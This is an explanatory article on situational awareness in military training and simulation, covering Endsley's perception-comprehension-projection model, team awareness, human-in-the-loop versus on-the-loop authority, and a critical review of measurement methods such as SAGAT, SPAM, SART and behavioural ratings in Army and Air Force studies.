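# Situational awareness in military training, simulation and automated combat systems

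## What is situational awareness, and where did the idea come from?

Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is present, what it means for the task and what will probably happen next. Pilots made the phrase common. Psychologists and engineers, who often write "situation awareness", took it up in the 1980s, and armed forces now apply it to everyone from riflemen to commanders.

*Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises* (Strater, Endsley and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, gives the example of two infantry platoon leaders who see the print of a certain type of vehicle track in soft ground. The experienced leader realises that enemy units have passed through the area, and moves his soldiers more stealthily from then on. The less experienced leader infers less from the print.

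Both men have level 1 awareness, or perception, in the scheme of Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later became Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, because they have noticed something that matters. Only the experienced man has level 2, comprehension, because he has connected the mark in the mud to his own plans and to what he knows about enemy vehicles. Level 3 is projection, which Strater and colleagues describe as anticipating where and when the enemy will strike, or how long reinforcements will take to arrive. The experienced man would reach it if he could work out where those vehicles had gone and when they might be back. His switch to a stealthier approach is a decision, which falls outside the three levels, and researchers have not always agreed on whether to count decisions as part of awareness.

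### The history of the phrase

Popular histories often begin with Oswald Boelcke, a German First World War ace who wrote rules for air fighting. The history site HistoryNet credits him with situational awareness, a "mysterious sixth sense" that separates aces from their victims. In Air & Space Magazine's *The Fighter Pilot’s Survival Guide*, the air power historian Richard Muller lists it among the things a modern airman would recognise in the fighting of 1918. Both apply a later term to earlier men. Accounts conflict on when the term itself appeared. Some trace it to the First World War, while the reference publisher EBSCO says pilots were using the idea by the Second World War but the term only since the 1980s.

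HistoryNet also repeats the claim that only one pilot in 15 has a better than even chance of surviving a first decisive combat, and that pilots who survive five such fights have 20 times the chance of surviving. These figures would fit a rare mental gift, luck, better aircraft or the early deaths of weak pilots equally well, and nobody measured the pilots' awareness.

The next part of the story is that US fighter crews came home from Korea and Vietnam convinced that awareness was the "ace factor" that decided air combat. This is more plausible, since veterans of Vietnam were still serving when the research began, but people usually repeat it without citing a dated document from either war.

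The written record of situational awareness starts late, possibly with a 1978 definition that calls it a "sixth sense". That date is somewhat uncertain because it rests on a single citation, in Lloyd Hitchcock's paper for a February 1993 conference in Orlando, published in Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*. A 1983 technical article used the term to describe the benefits of a touch-screen navigation display, and Endsley published her formal definition in 1988. By October 1989 there was enough interest in the subject for AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research, to hold a symposium on it in Copenhagen. The papers make up AGARD's *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations*. In January 1990 work began on a review for a US Air Force laboratory, which was published in Fracker's *Measures of Situation Awareness* (1991).

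The field already existed in 1991, when the Air Force Chief of Staff, the service's most senior officer, asked about situational awareness. He wanted to know what it is, whether the Air Force could measure it, whether it could select people for pilot training on their potential for it, and what difference training makes (Bell and Waag, 1997, *Using Observer Ratings to Assess Situational Awareness in Tactical Air Environments*). The Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory set up a research programme in response. Another branch of the laboratory soon produced *Situation Awareness* (Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues, 1994), a volume of papers with an annotated bibliography.

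Researchers did not agree on what situational awareness is. Participants at the Orlando conference concluded that the concept was important and difficult, but complained that the theories had too little data behind them and that there was no consensus on measures. Gilson and colleagues, as editors, declined to offer a definition. The term spread anyway. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found 2,860 empirical studies across 11 fields. Driving had the most, with 600, followed by health care with 572 and aviation, where the research started, with 428.

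### Two definitions

The Air Staff, the service's headquarters staff, answered the Chief's first question with a working definition, published in 1992 in an article called "Desperately seeking SA". It describes a pilot's "continuous perception of self and aircraft" against a changing background of flying, threats and mission, and adds the ability to forecast and "then execute tasks based on that perception". Endsley's 1988 definition, which she built into a full theory in 1995, has three parts that match her levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Her definition does not include deciding and acting, which come afterwards.

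Suppose two pilots have the same accurate picture of a fight, but one fumbles the missile launch. That pilot has less situational awareness than the other under the Air Staff's definition, but the same amount under Endsley's, which treats the fumble as a separate problem.

Bell and Waag adopted the Air Staff's definition because it stayed close to what pilots have to do. They acknowledged that it combines mental processes, tasks and the links between them, which makes awareness very hard to separate from everything else that makes a pilot good at air combat. Fighter pilots seem to have agreed with the Air Staff. When 206 F-15 pilots wrote down what the term meant to them, the most common phrases included a three-dimensional image of the whole situation and the projection of that situation in time, as well as the quality of decisions.

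The broad definition may do no harm when a squadron commander is choosing whom to send up, but Endsley's suits an experimenter better. It treats awareness as a state of knowledge, so the experimenter can compare it with ground truth (the actual state of the situation) without waiting to see who wins. SAGAT, her technique of freezing a simulation to ask questions about it, is based on this idea. Her definition is also more useful when machines do part of the work. An automated weapon may carry out its task perfectly while the person beside it has little idea of what is happening, and a definition that includes carrying out the task would tend to hide this.

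The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998), a chapter in a study of how to represent human behaviour in military simulations, also distinguishes situation awareness from situation assessment. Awareness is the state of knowledge, and assessment is the process of arriving at it. Both are abbreviated to SA, which has added to the confusion. The chapter lists nine rival definitions, including one by Nadine Sarter and David Woods that treats the term as "just a label" for a variety of mental activities.

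### How Endsley's model works

*Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in the Infantry Operational Environment* (Endsley, Holder and colleagues, 2000) adapts Endsley's model from aviation to soldiers on foot. It first scores eight published models against 12 requirements, such as compatibility with accepted psychology and usefulness for measurement. Endsley's model of the individual met nine, and a model of teams she co-wrote met ten. These scores are weak evidence that people's minds work this way, because Endsley was the report's first author and the exercise tested the models' suitability rather than their truth. The value of her model lies more in how it combines existing psychological findings about attention and memory.

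Situational awareness depends on a person's goals, because these determine what the person needs to know. *Analysis of Infantry Situation Awareness Training Requirements* (Strater, Jones and Endsley, 2001) points out that a platoon leader needs fine detail about his own patch of ground, while his battalion commander needs much less detail about a wider area. Someone who is aware of the wrong things can therefore lack situational awareness. In November 1965, North Vietnamese infantry overran an American battalion in Vietnam's Ia Drang valley, which took 276 casualties. Its commander later recalled of the first hour, "I was acting more as a platoon leader than a battalion commander."

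Information reaches the soldier through his own senses, other people and electronic equipment. He cannot attend to everything at once, so he samples the sources in quick succession, in an order he has learned from experience. When too much arrives at once, he narrows his attention to a few sources. To pick the right ones, he must already have a rough idea of the rest, which is the knowledge he is short of. Stress and fatigue further reduce how much he can attend to; the troops at Ia Drang, for example, had been awake for 60 hours.

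Information that gets through has to pass into working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine facts. Comprehension puts a heavy load on working memory. Projection adds more, because the person must keep in mind present and future conditions, the rules by which one leads to the other, and suitable actions. Similarly, Adams and Pew write in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that airline crews maintain awareness using mental resources that the task itself also needs.

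Experienced people cope with the limits of their attention in combat by using mental models, their lasting understanding of how a system or a kind of situation works. A soldier with a good model who sees the track in the mud recognises a familiar pattern and recalls from long-term memory what it means and what is likely to happen next. This takes almost no attention, because he doesn't have to reason step by step from the track to the enemy. Mental models also help people fill gaps in their information. Someone who knows which vehicles are in a convoy can estimate its speed and arrival time without measuring anything.

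Goals also steer attention. A soldier who knows what he is trying to find out looks for it, while a novice mostly reacts to whatever is loud or moving. A skilled soldier has to be able to do both and switch quickly between them, because an unexpected explosion may mean his current goal is the wrong one.

Endsley and colleagues acknowledge that these shortcuts can cause errors. People take in information faster when it matches their expectations, but make more mistakes when it doesn't, sometimes misinterpreting what they see to make it fit. Habit can also cause errors. A radio operator who logs every message by routine may simply log one that he should have rushed to the commander. And because people use their current picture of the situation to decide where to look next, a wrong picture can persist.

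Decision and action come last. They change the situation, and the person has to take it in again.

### The map on the screen

Many soldiers use the phrase more narrowly. According to the National Research Council, the military usually took it to mean knowing where friendly and enemy troops are, often without regard to their movement. The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command wrote this meaning into its plans in 1994, defining situational awareness as accurate, up-to-the-minute information on the locations of friends, enemies, neutrals and civilians, together with a "common, relevant picture of the battlefield". Defined this way, awareness is something an army can acquire by buying and installing equipment.

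Positions are valuable and hard to get, and the Council notes that much of military intelligence does little besides finding them. But a soldier who sees an enemy symbol on a display learns about as much as the inexperienced platoon leader learned from the track, because someone still has to interpret it. The symbol may also be wrong. Endsley and colleagues report that the first soldiers to train with digital command displays, at Fort Hood in Texas, learned to discount enemy information more than a few minutes old. Once they were in the fight, they tended to ignore what the displays showed of enemy forces close by. In the psychologist's sense, those soldiers had rather good situational awareness, which included knowing how far to trust the displays.

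Engineers have since extended the term to machines as well. Fang and colleagues include robots and drones among the things that researchers now say have situational awareness. Endsley and colleagues, however, hold that it exists only inside an individual, as a mental picture.

### Teams

This makes a group's awareness slightly tricky to define. Endsley defines team awareness as the degree to which every member knows what they need to know for their own job. If two soldiers need a fact and only one has it, the team's awareness falls short, however well that soldier knows it.

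Shared awareness is the degree to which team members have the same correct picture of the things they all need to know. In a squad preparing an ambush, the soldiers watching the target and those providing covering fire have different tasks, but both groups must agree on where the target is, or the fire will start at the wrong moment or go in the wrong direction. Neither group needs every detail the other has, and passing it all on would make the important information harder to notice.

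The original definition, from Endsley and William Jones in 1997, requires only that team members' pictures match, so the word "correct" has to be added. Two soldiers who disagree at least have a chance of discovering that one of them is mistaken. Endsley and colleagues consider a shared error the most dangerous case, because nothing inside the team will expose it and the squad may carry on until it walks into an ambush. The National Research Council wrote in 1998 that it was not known how much of a common picture a team needs to do well.

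### Simulations, supervision and the loop

Much of the evidence on awareness comes from simulations, which armed forces classify by whether the people and equipment are real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment in mock combat, as in a field exercise with blank ammunition. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. Examples include cockpit simulators and the computer-generated town where Strater and colleagues had officers lead simulated platoon missions. In a constructive simulation, the people in the fight are also simulated, and human players give orders from outside it, as staff officers do in a computer wargame.

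Real training systems mix the types. The National Research Council examined one, the small unit tactical trainer, in which human trainees fought computer-controlled enemies. Each enemy had a list of the individuals it had detected and their locations. The program could not infer that several individuals might make up a squad, so its situational awareness stopped at level 1, and the Council doubted that it could produce inventive tactics.

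Outside the simulator, machines have also taken over parts of the fighting task. In supervisory control, a person monitors a machine and intervenes instead of doing the task by hand. Fang and colleagues describe this change from controller to supervisor or collaborator as the distinguishing feature of research on autonomous systems. A decision support system is less autonomous software that gathers and interprets data and proposes actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person.

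Two further terms describe how much a machine may do without permission. A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If an air-defence battery detects something it classifies as an incoming missile and the operator does nothing, the battery holds its fire if the operator is in the loop and shoots if the operator is on the loop. Both terms describe authority rather than awareness, and an operator may have full authority to approve a launch while knowing only that a symbol has appeared on the screen. In 2000, Endsley and colleagues were already advising "great caution" about automation and decision aids for army command posts, because soldiers who no longer perform a task themselves may lose track of it.

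## How is awareness measured in a simulator?

To score a soldier's understanding of a fight, a researcher needs an accurate account to compare it with. People may disagree after a field exercise about where everyone was at a given minute, but a simulator usually keeps a record. It can also be paused. The best-tested measures of situational awareness rely on the record, the ability to pause, or both.

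### Stopping the fight to ask questions

The best-known measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). It starts long before the simulation with a task analysis, in which researchers interview experienced people about the goals of a job, the decisions it involves, and the information needed to make them. When Strater and colleagues adapted SAGAT for US Army platoon leaders in urban combat, they interviewed six infantry officers for about two hours each and identified seven main goals. One branch of their analysis runs from avoiding casualties to avoiding detection, then to predicting the enemy's behaviour. It ends in a list of things the leader would like to know, such as where the enemy's observation posts are and how much cover is nearby. The list leaves out doctrine and the rules of engagement, which don't change during a mission.

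The researchers then turn the list into questions. Each must have a correct answer at any moment of the mission and must test what the leader knows rather than what he would do about it. Strater and colleagues wrote 21 questions. Asking how many casualties the platoon has suffered tests perception, which enemy element is the greatest threat tests comprehension, and what the enemy will do in the next five minutes tests projection.

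During the mission, the simulation freezes without warning and the displays go blank, so the participant must answer from memory. In the platoon-leader study, a researcher brought the officer a laptop on a cart and gave him up to four minutes. He first dragged icons on a map to show where he believed his squads, the neighbouring platoons and the enemy were. The other questions followed in random order, and then the fight resumed where it had stopped. Afterwards, the researchers scored his answers against ground truth.

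The officers showed little sign of preparing for the questions once they expected them. Their scores did not improve from one halt to the next, and on three questions they fell after the first halt.

### Captains and lieutenants

Strater and colleagues used these questions to compare seven captains who had led platoons with seven lieutenants who had not. Each officer commanded a simulated platoon in a virtual copy of a training village at Fort Benning, Georgia, while other people played his commander and squad leaders. The researchers froze an assault and a defence three times each. They used 13 of the 21 questions, dropping those that the simulator or the missions could not support, such as whether the troops were tired.

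The captains were better at placing the enemy on the map and at identifying the strongest enemy position and the greatest threat. The lieutenants were better at identifying the strongest friendly element. Strater and colleagues conclude that leaders shift their attention from their own side to the enemy as they gain experience. They cite an earlier card-sorting study in which novices first asked mainly for information about friendly forces, while experienced officers tended to prefer information about the enemy. The claim about novices is weaker than the claim about experienced leaders, because it rests on a single question and the captains were also better at saying where their own platoon was.

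The overall score showed no difference between the groups, but such a score can hide differences in what people know. Suppose a captain correctly answers 80% of the questions about the enemy and 50% of those about his own side, while a lieutenant gets 50% and 80%. If there are equal numbers of each kind of question, both men average 65%. The average alone would suggest that experience makes no difference to awareness.

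It is therefore better to analyse the questions separately, though this creates more opportunities for a chance result. The 13 questions produced 16 scores, because the map counted as four. If experience had no effect, about 0.8 of the 16 scores would be expected to show a difference at the usual 5% threshold. Five did, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the scores overlap, since an officer who misplaces the enemy on the map will also struggle to say where the enemy is strongest. There were also only seven people in each group. The shift towards the enemy is plausible, but a larger repeat study is needed to test it.

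Ground truth was also less certain in this study than the term suggests, because the simulator did not depict the enemy or the neighbouring platoons. Officers heard shots and saw their effects, but nobody was at the place the shots came from. The researchers had to work out the right answers from the script, the briefing and a key filled in by the man playing the commander, and they gave officers the benefit of the doubt. This leniency does no harm if it applies equally to everyone, which is easier to ensure when the marker doesn't know whose map he is marking.

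The scenario can also make a question easy. Officers reported their casualties much more accurately in the defence than in the assault, but in the defence nobody was hit until at least the third halt, so the answer was usually zero. Comparing two people at the same moment of the same mission is therefore much safer than comparing scores between missions.

### Asking while the task runs

Freezing the simulation works well enough with one officer in a booth, but it is much harder in large exercises. Denning, Carolan and Bennett (2004), in *Employing Mission Essential Competencies in Situation Awareness Assessment*, describe US Air Force exercises that linked simulators at more than 20 sites. They expected that stops of two to five minutes would disrupt everyone's tactics and be "disastrous" for keeping the simulators synchronised.

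The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the task keeps running and the displays stay on. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when he has a moment. Researchers then time how long he takes to answer correctly. Someone who already knows will answer at once, someone who knows where to look will take slightly longer, and someone who has lost track will have to search. The method has some appeal because people with good displays don't need to memorise everything on them.

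Asking questions while the simulation is running makes the score harder to interpret. A slow answer may mean that the person is busy rather than unaware. A busy person can also delay answering until things calm down, so the researcher doesn't measure awareness at the busiest moments. A question can also change the awareness it is meant to measure. For example, a squad leader who is asked whether there are enemies in his sector will probably check.

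Researchers can disguise a question that tests awareness as normal radio traffic. *Measuring Situation Awareness for Dismounted Infantry Squads* (Lampton, Endsley and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which a confederate playing the platoon leader radios the squad leader with questions such as how long he can stay where he is without endangering his squad. The confederate records the reply and the true answer on a touch screen.

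Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, propose measuring awareness from the reports soldiers already make, without asking extra questions. Commanders tell their units which facts about the enemy and the surroundings they most need, and soldiers report these facts as they find them. Testers could score the reports for accuracy, completeness and speed. This would suit live trials, where freezing the action is impractical and sometimes dangerous, although the testers would still need to know the ground truth. Nobody had validated the idea when the paper was written.

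*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is the largest comparison of SAGAT and SPAM, covering 243 studies. Endsley's main criterion is sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference expected from theory, such as that between a good display and a bad one. SAGAT scored 94%, SPAM 64%, and other real-time questions 73%. She also found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that tested for this, while none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT. Her review found no support for another common complaint, that SAGAT mostly measures working memory.

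The 94% figure needs scrutiny because it comes from Endsley, who invented SAGAT. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, explains that it is based on 64 studies that used SAGAT as she intended, with adequate samples and separate analysis of questions or levels. Across all 152 relevant studies, the figure was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's. Every measure's score is somewhat inflated, because the criterion assumes that the theory was right each time and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find a difference. The ranking is probably correct, but a researcher using SAGAT should not expect a 94% chance of success.

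*Measuring Situation Awareness* also recommends SAGAT as current best practice, but notes that little has been published on its reliability. One study of nursing students reported internal consistency between 0.37 and 0.72, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low values are less worrying for SAGAT than for a personality test. If knowing about the enemy is separate from knowing about one's own side, as the results for captains and lieutenants suggest, answers to the questions shouldn't correlate very closely.

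### Asking people to rate themselves

Self-rating is much cheaper. The most popular form is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which people fill in after the mission. The sheet that Denning and colleagues reproduce has 14 items, each rated from 1 to 7. Most fall into three groups: the demands the situation made on attention, the attention the person had available, and how well he understood what was going on. The usual score is

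awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Two pilots might each rate their understanding at 5 and their supply at 4. One had a quiet flight and rates demand at 3, so he scores 6. The other had a hectic flight and rates demand at 6, so he scores 3. The formula gives the second pilot half the awareness score of the first, even though both rated their understanding the same.

This is why critics say that SART largely measures workload. Workload and awareness are also related. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. A workload questionnaire might therefore correlate slightly with awareness in some experiments without measuring it.

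The more basic difficulty is that people can't report what they have missed. A platoon leader who hasn't noticed the ambush over the next hill can truthfully say he feels well informed. In the Fort Benning study, captains and lieutenants did not differ in how they rated their own awareness. An earlier meta-analysis by Endsley (2020) compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM, and most of the studies in it found no significant correlation. She argues that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. People who have just won can also rate themselves higher, because they tend to assume they knew what they were doing.

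Confidence is worth measuring separately from awareness. People who score high on confidence but low on SAGAT are dangerous because they are more likely to act on a picture they wrongly believe is complete.

Self-ratings are still used largely because they are convenient. Green and colleagues, who evaluate military equipment at the Institute for Defense Analyses, write that most awareness measurement in operational testing, the final trials before equipment reaches the forces, is done with questionnaires. They consider this inadequate for systems that are supposed to improve awareness. *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises* (Matthews and Beal, 2002) explains why the army finds it hard to do better. Most infantry training takes place outdoors, and leaders dislike interrupting it to measure what they may regard as "elusive psychological constructs". Matthews and Beal gave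 a self-rating scale to 16 cadets after a mock assault. The eight platoon leaders rated their awareness higher than the eight squad leaders did. The platoon leaders had a broader view of the mission and may have known more, but without ground truth we can't tell whether their ratings reflect greater awareness or the confidence that comes with being in charge.

### Watching what people do

An observer can see things that the participant has missed, but can't directly observe what he is thinking. Strater and colleagues therefore based the Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating Scale (SABARS), which they developed alongside their SAGAT questions, on behaviour. An experienced soldier rates the leader from "very poor" to "very good" on 28 behaviours that ought to produce awareness, such as asking squad leaders for information or positioning himself where he can see the main effort.

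In the Fort Benning study, the captains scored higher than the lieutenants on two of the four groups of behaviours that the researchers could distinguish. But the only observer, a retired infantry officer, knew which men were captains, and Strater and colleagues acknowledge that he may have seen better behaviour because he expected it. Leaders he rated highly for focusing on the big picture also tended to place the enemy correctly on the map, which is somewhat better evidence. These ratings accounted for 31% of the variation in how accurately leaders placed the enemy. In the cadets' field exercise, the general awareness item on SABARS strongly predicted ratings of the leaders' performance, but this is weaker evidence because both measures are opinions.

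The most ambitious use of ratings was the US Air Force's study of F-15C pilots. Bell and Waag wanted a method that would work in real aircraft as well as simulators, which ruled out SAGAT. They listed 31 elements of awareness, from tactical knowledge to radar sorting, and had 238 pilots in 11 squadrons rated by themselves, their supervisors and their peers. A single peer's rating was moderately reliable, at 0.60, but the pooled ratings of a squadron reached 0.97. Supervisors' and peers' ratings correlated at about 0.9, while the pilots' ratings of themselves correlated with the others at only 0.45 to 0.57.

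Bell and Waag then put 40 flight leads through a week of simulated combat, with nine sorties of four engagements each, and planted events to test their awareness. In one scenario, two F-15s defend an airfield against two bombers and two escorting fighters, which start 80 nautical miles away. At 35 miles the fighters manoeuvre and dive to break the F-15s' radar contact, and at 15 miles the bombers turn hard and descend. The pilot's response when the contacts disappear shows something of what he has understood, without anyone stopping the fight to ask him. Two retired fighter pilots, who did not know the squadron ratings, watched every engagement and agreed on a score.

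The observers' awareness scores correlated with the squadron ratings at 0.56, so each accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other. With 40 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.74. This is decent evidence that squadrons were recognising something real and fairly stable about their pilots, since observers who didn't know the pilots could partly reproduce the ratings within a week. Bell and Waag also write that the ratings correlate with "mission success", but the figure they give compares the ratings with the observers' awareness scores. They don't report a correlation with aircraft shot down or airfields saved.

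It is also unclear whether squadrons were recognising awareness. Peers rated each pilot separately on awareness and on general ability as a fighter pilot, and the two ratings correlated at 0.98. Two sets of ratings of the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.97, should correlate at about 0.97, so the peers effectively did not distinguish awareness from general ability.

The correlation of 0.98 may mean that people form one overall impression of a colleague and apply it to whatever the form asks. The supervisors' ratings also suggest this, since their internal consistency across the 31 elements was 0.99, so supervisors who rated a pilot highly for discipline also tended to rate him highly for spatial ability and for working the radar. Alternatively, the pilots may be right that awareness is simply what makes a good fighter pilot, a view the Air Staff's definition encourages by including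 carrying out the task. Even then, one would expect a few pilots to see everything but shoot badly, or to fly well but lose track of the enemy, and so high a correlation leaves almost no room for them.

The second reading seems more likely. The ratings could help a squadron commander choose a flight lead, but would do little for an instructor who needs to know what a weak pilot fails to notice. They also can't show whether awareness causes skill, because they don't measure the two separately.

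When Denning and colleagues asked instructors on the US Air Force's weapons instructor courses how they judged their students' awareness, the most consistent answer was that they could do it accurately only after the mission, once they had reviewed the recordings of displays and radio calls in detail.

### Eyes, hearts and brains

Sensors could measure awareness continuously without interrupting the task or relying on anyone's opinion. Eye tracking is the most common method. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed studies that compared such signals with direct measures of awareness. Ten of the eye-tracking studies used SAGAT or a variant of it, and four of these found that its scores correlated significantly with at least one eye measure. That is not a strong record, given how many measures a tracker produces. Measures under some conscious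 control, such as how long people look at something, did better than blinking and pupil size. The three studies of brain activity were more encouraging, as all of them found correlations with question-based scores.

Eye tracking records where a person looked, which is at most evidence of perception, and better equipment won't change that. Both platoon leaders from the earlier example would produce the same eye-tracking data when they looked at the vehicle track in the mud, though only one of them understood it. Changes in heart rate and pupil size may not reflect awareness, because both also respond to workload and stress, and pupils respond to light.

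Most of the recent evidence on measurement comes from outside the armed forces. *Measuring Situation Awareness* counted 38 tools, 26 used with health workers and nine with pilots, and found limited evidence of quality for most of the 38. Salmon and colleagues, in *Situation awareness measurement*, reviewed the older techniques for use in command and control and concluded that none was yet both valid and reliable.

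### Does awareness predict performance?

Armies care about awareness mainly because they expect it to help people fight. The useful evidence on this comes from studies that measure awareness and victory separately, because inferring awareness from victory would make the reasoning circular.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. A moderate correlation is conventionally around 0.3, which would leave about nine-tenths of the variation in performance to other factors. This association is much weaker than the fighter pilots' belief that awareness decides the fight would suggest. It may be about what one should expect, though, since a soldier can know exactly where the enemy is and still miss or be outnumbered, and luck can also decide who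 wins.

The strength of the association between awareness and performance depends on the measure. Green and colleagues, drawing on earlier meta-analyses, report that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance about equally well, that SART predicts it only weakly, and that the self-rating scale Matthews and Beal gave their cadets does not predict it at all. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that researchers have found SAGAT scores do not significantly predict performance in sport, possibly because strength and speed matter so much there. Infantry combat may resemble sport in this respect more than air traffic control does.

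Selective publication probably inflates all these figures. A correlation also doesn't show that raising someone's awareness would improve their performance. Experience may improve both knowledge and marksmanship, and the two would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

### Does more information help a squad?

Equipment that gives soldiers more information may raise their awareness or only add to their load. In *Measuring Situational Awareness at the Small Unit Tactical Level* (2015), Bew, Baker and colleagues tested this with Nett Warrior, which the US Army was then issuing to soldiers on foot. The system used an ordinary smartphone to show them a live picture of the area around them. The Army had been judging it by figures such as the proportion of messages that got through, which describe the network rather than what the soldier knows.

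Eleven groups of three cadets from the US Military Academy led a squad through a virtual town. After one practice mission elsewhere, each group ran the mission twice, once with Nett Warrior and once without, in random order. They had a paper map and written orders both times. Partway through, a civilian told them about a hostage and the task became a rescue, so cadets could not rely on memorised orders. The researchers asked questions before the start, at three unannounced pauses, and at the end, and gave one point for each right answer.

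Cadets scored 4.6 points higher on average with the device (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.6). About three-quarters of the scores with the device matched or beat the best score without it. The cadets had no formal training on the device, so practised users might have gained more.

This is a very large effect, and part of it probably comes from the design. The questions covered the cadets' location and the units around them, which is the kind of information the device displays. SAGAT requires the researcher to blank the displays during a freeze, but Bew and colleagues do not mention taking the phones away. If the cadets could look at the screen while answering, the test partly measured whether they could read it. The published interval and test value imply 24 pairs of scores, whereas 11 groups should give 11 pairs and 33 cadets should give 33. Cadets in the same group shared the same fight,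 so their scores are not independent, and the interval is probably too narrow.

Even if the gain in awareness is real, the experiment does not show that it helped the squads. Bew and colleagues do not report how well the squads fought or whether they rescued the hostage faster. After each run, every cadet filled in a questionnaire on mental demand, effort and frustration. The answers could have indicated whether the extra information was a burden, but they are not reported.

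## Does simulator training improve awareness?

Simulator training makes people better at fighting in simulators, often by a wide margin, but it is much less certain that they become more aware in a real aircraft or on a real street. Few studies have tested trainees outside the simulator, and those that have usually used small groups or weak measures of awareness.

### What trainers try to change

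When Strater and colleagues asked 43 infantry trainers what new platoon leaders get wrong, the most common complaint was poor time management. The other complaints covered all three levels of awareness. New leaders did not ask their squads for information or listen to the company's radio net, and they missed facts about the enemy. They had trouble combining reports into one picture. They also planned too little for things going wrong and misjudged how fast the platoon would use ammunition.

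Some of this looks like poor scanning, which means not checking each source of information often enough or in a sensible order. But knowing where to look depends on a leader's mental models, so Strater and colleagues recommend teaching leaders to recognize patterns. The trainer shows many typical situations, points out the cues that matter in each, explains what they mean and what usually follows, and corrects the trainee's mistakes. Platoon leaders already learn this way in field exercises, but it can take them years to see enough situations.

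Anticipation needs separate practice. Good leaders use quiet periods to think through what might go wrong, so they aren't working it out for the first time under fire. For communication, existing courses already covered radio procedure, but new leaders lacked a sense of what other people needed to know. Strater and colleagues give "I didn't realize they needed to know that" as a typical explanation.

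More senior officers, by contrast, get too many reports. *Enhancing Decision-Making by Explicitly Training Battlefield Visualization Skills* (Zaientz, Holt and colleagues, 2005) presents training designed for company commanders who have to seal off and search part of a town. Such a commander has to consider the enemy, the terrain, his own troops, the time available and the local population, and he can't reconsider all of them every time a report comes in. Experienced commanders check whether a report changes the situation, and look deeper only if it does. This saves a lot of attention, but it works only if the commander's existing picture of the situation is roughly right.

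Simulators are useful for all of these skills because trainees can watch a replay in an after-action review and compare what they believed at the time with what was happening. For example, a leader who was sure a building was empty can see the men who were inside it.

### A week of simulated air combat

Distributed Mission Operations is the US Air Force's name for training in networked simulators, where pilots practise fighting as a team. The largest study of it is *Distributed Mission Operations Within-Simulator Training Effectiveness Baseline Study* (Schreiber and Bennett, 2006). Between 2002 and 2004, 76 teams with 384 F-16 pilots, about a fifth of the Air Force's total, each spent a week at a research site in Mesa, Arizona. Together they flew more than 3,000 engagements.

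The week had nine sessions of three and a half hours. In a typical session, the pilots spent an hour on the briefing, an hour flying and an hour and a half on the review. Large screens replayed the fight from above and from each cockpit, with the radio calls. The instructors made the fights harder during the week by adding enemies or making them more reactive.

To measure improvement, Schreiber and Bennett had each team defend an airfield in three engagements on Monday and three on Friday. In each, four F-16s faced six enemy fighters and two bombers. A controller in a simulated radar aircraft told the pilots about the fighters, but his radar could not detect anything below 10,000 feet, where the bombers were flying. While under attack from the fighters, the pilots had to find the bombers with their own radar and identify them by eye before shooting. This is a fairly good practical test of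 awareness, because a team that concentrates on the obvious threat will lose the airfield. The pilots did not know that Friday's engagements were mirror images of Monday's.

Recordings from 53 of the teams were complete enough to analyse. They showed large improvements:

| Measure | Change from Monday to Friday |
|---|---|
| Enemy bombers reaching their target | 58% fewer |
| F-16s lost | 55% fewer |
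| Bombers shot down before reaching the base | 75% more |
| All enemy aircraft shot down | 9% more |
| Time with enemies closer than the range at which an F-16 can safely turn away | 55% less |
| Share of the F-16s' long-range missiles that killed their target | 7% higher |

These teams did better while spending less time too close to the enemy. This matters because a team could also save the airfield by taking more risks.

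Experts also rated the pilots' awareness. The average rating from those who watched live, and so knew which day it was, rose from 0.96 on Monday to 2.33 on Friday. Ratings from recordings, made without knowing the team or the day, rose about half as much, from 1.44 to 2.17. This comparison is rough because the two sets of ratings cover different numbers of engagements, but the live raters' expectation of improvement probably explains much of the difference.

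A gain of 0.73 is still substantial, and larger than the average gain of 0.48 across the 32 skills in the blind ratings. But it may partly reflect winning, because an expert who sees a team save its airfield is likely to rate its awareness higher.

Before and after the week, pilots rated 105 pairs of air combat concepts, such as building a picture of the fight and allocating radars, by how closely related they thought the two were. If training had changed their mental models, these ratings should have changed, but the pattern stayed almost the same, which does not fit the other results. Schreiber and Bennett suspect that the concepts were too abstract. It seems at least as likely that pilots with around 1,000 hours in the F-16 already understood air combat, and that the week made them faster and better coordinated.

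### From the simulator to the aircraft

Transfer of training is the extent to which skill gained in a simulator carries over to the real task. Measuring it requires training only one of two similar groups in the simulator, then testing both in real aircraft. The Mesa study had no untrained group, and all its testing took place in the simulator.

The pilots may therefore have done better on Friday because they had improved at air combat or at working with their three teammates, and they may also have learned how to beat this particular simulator. Schreiber and Bennett think the last effect was small, since the pilots were comfortable with the controls within the first hour. But a computer program flew all the enemy aircraft, and a pilot who fights it in 40 engagements will probably learn some of its patterns, which differ from those of real opponents.

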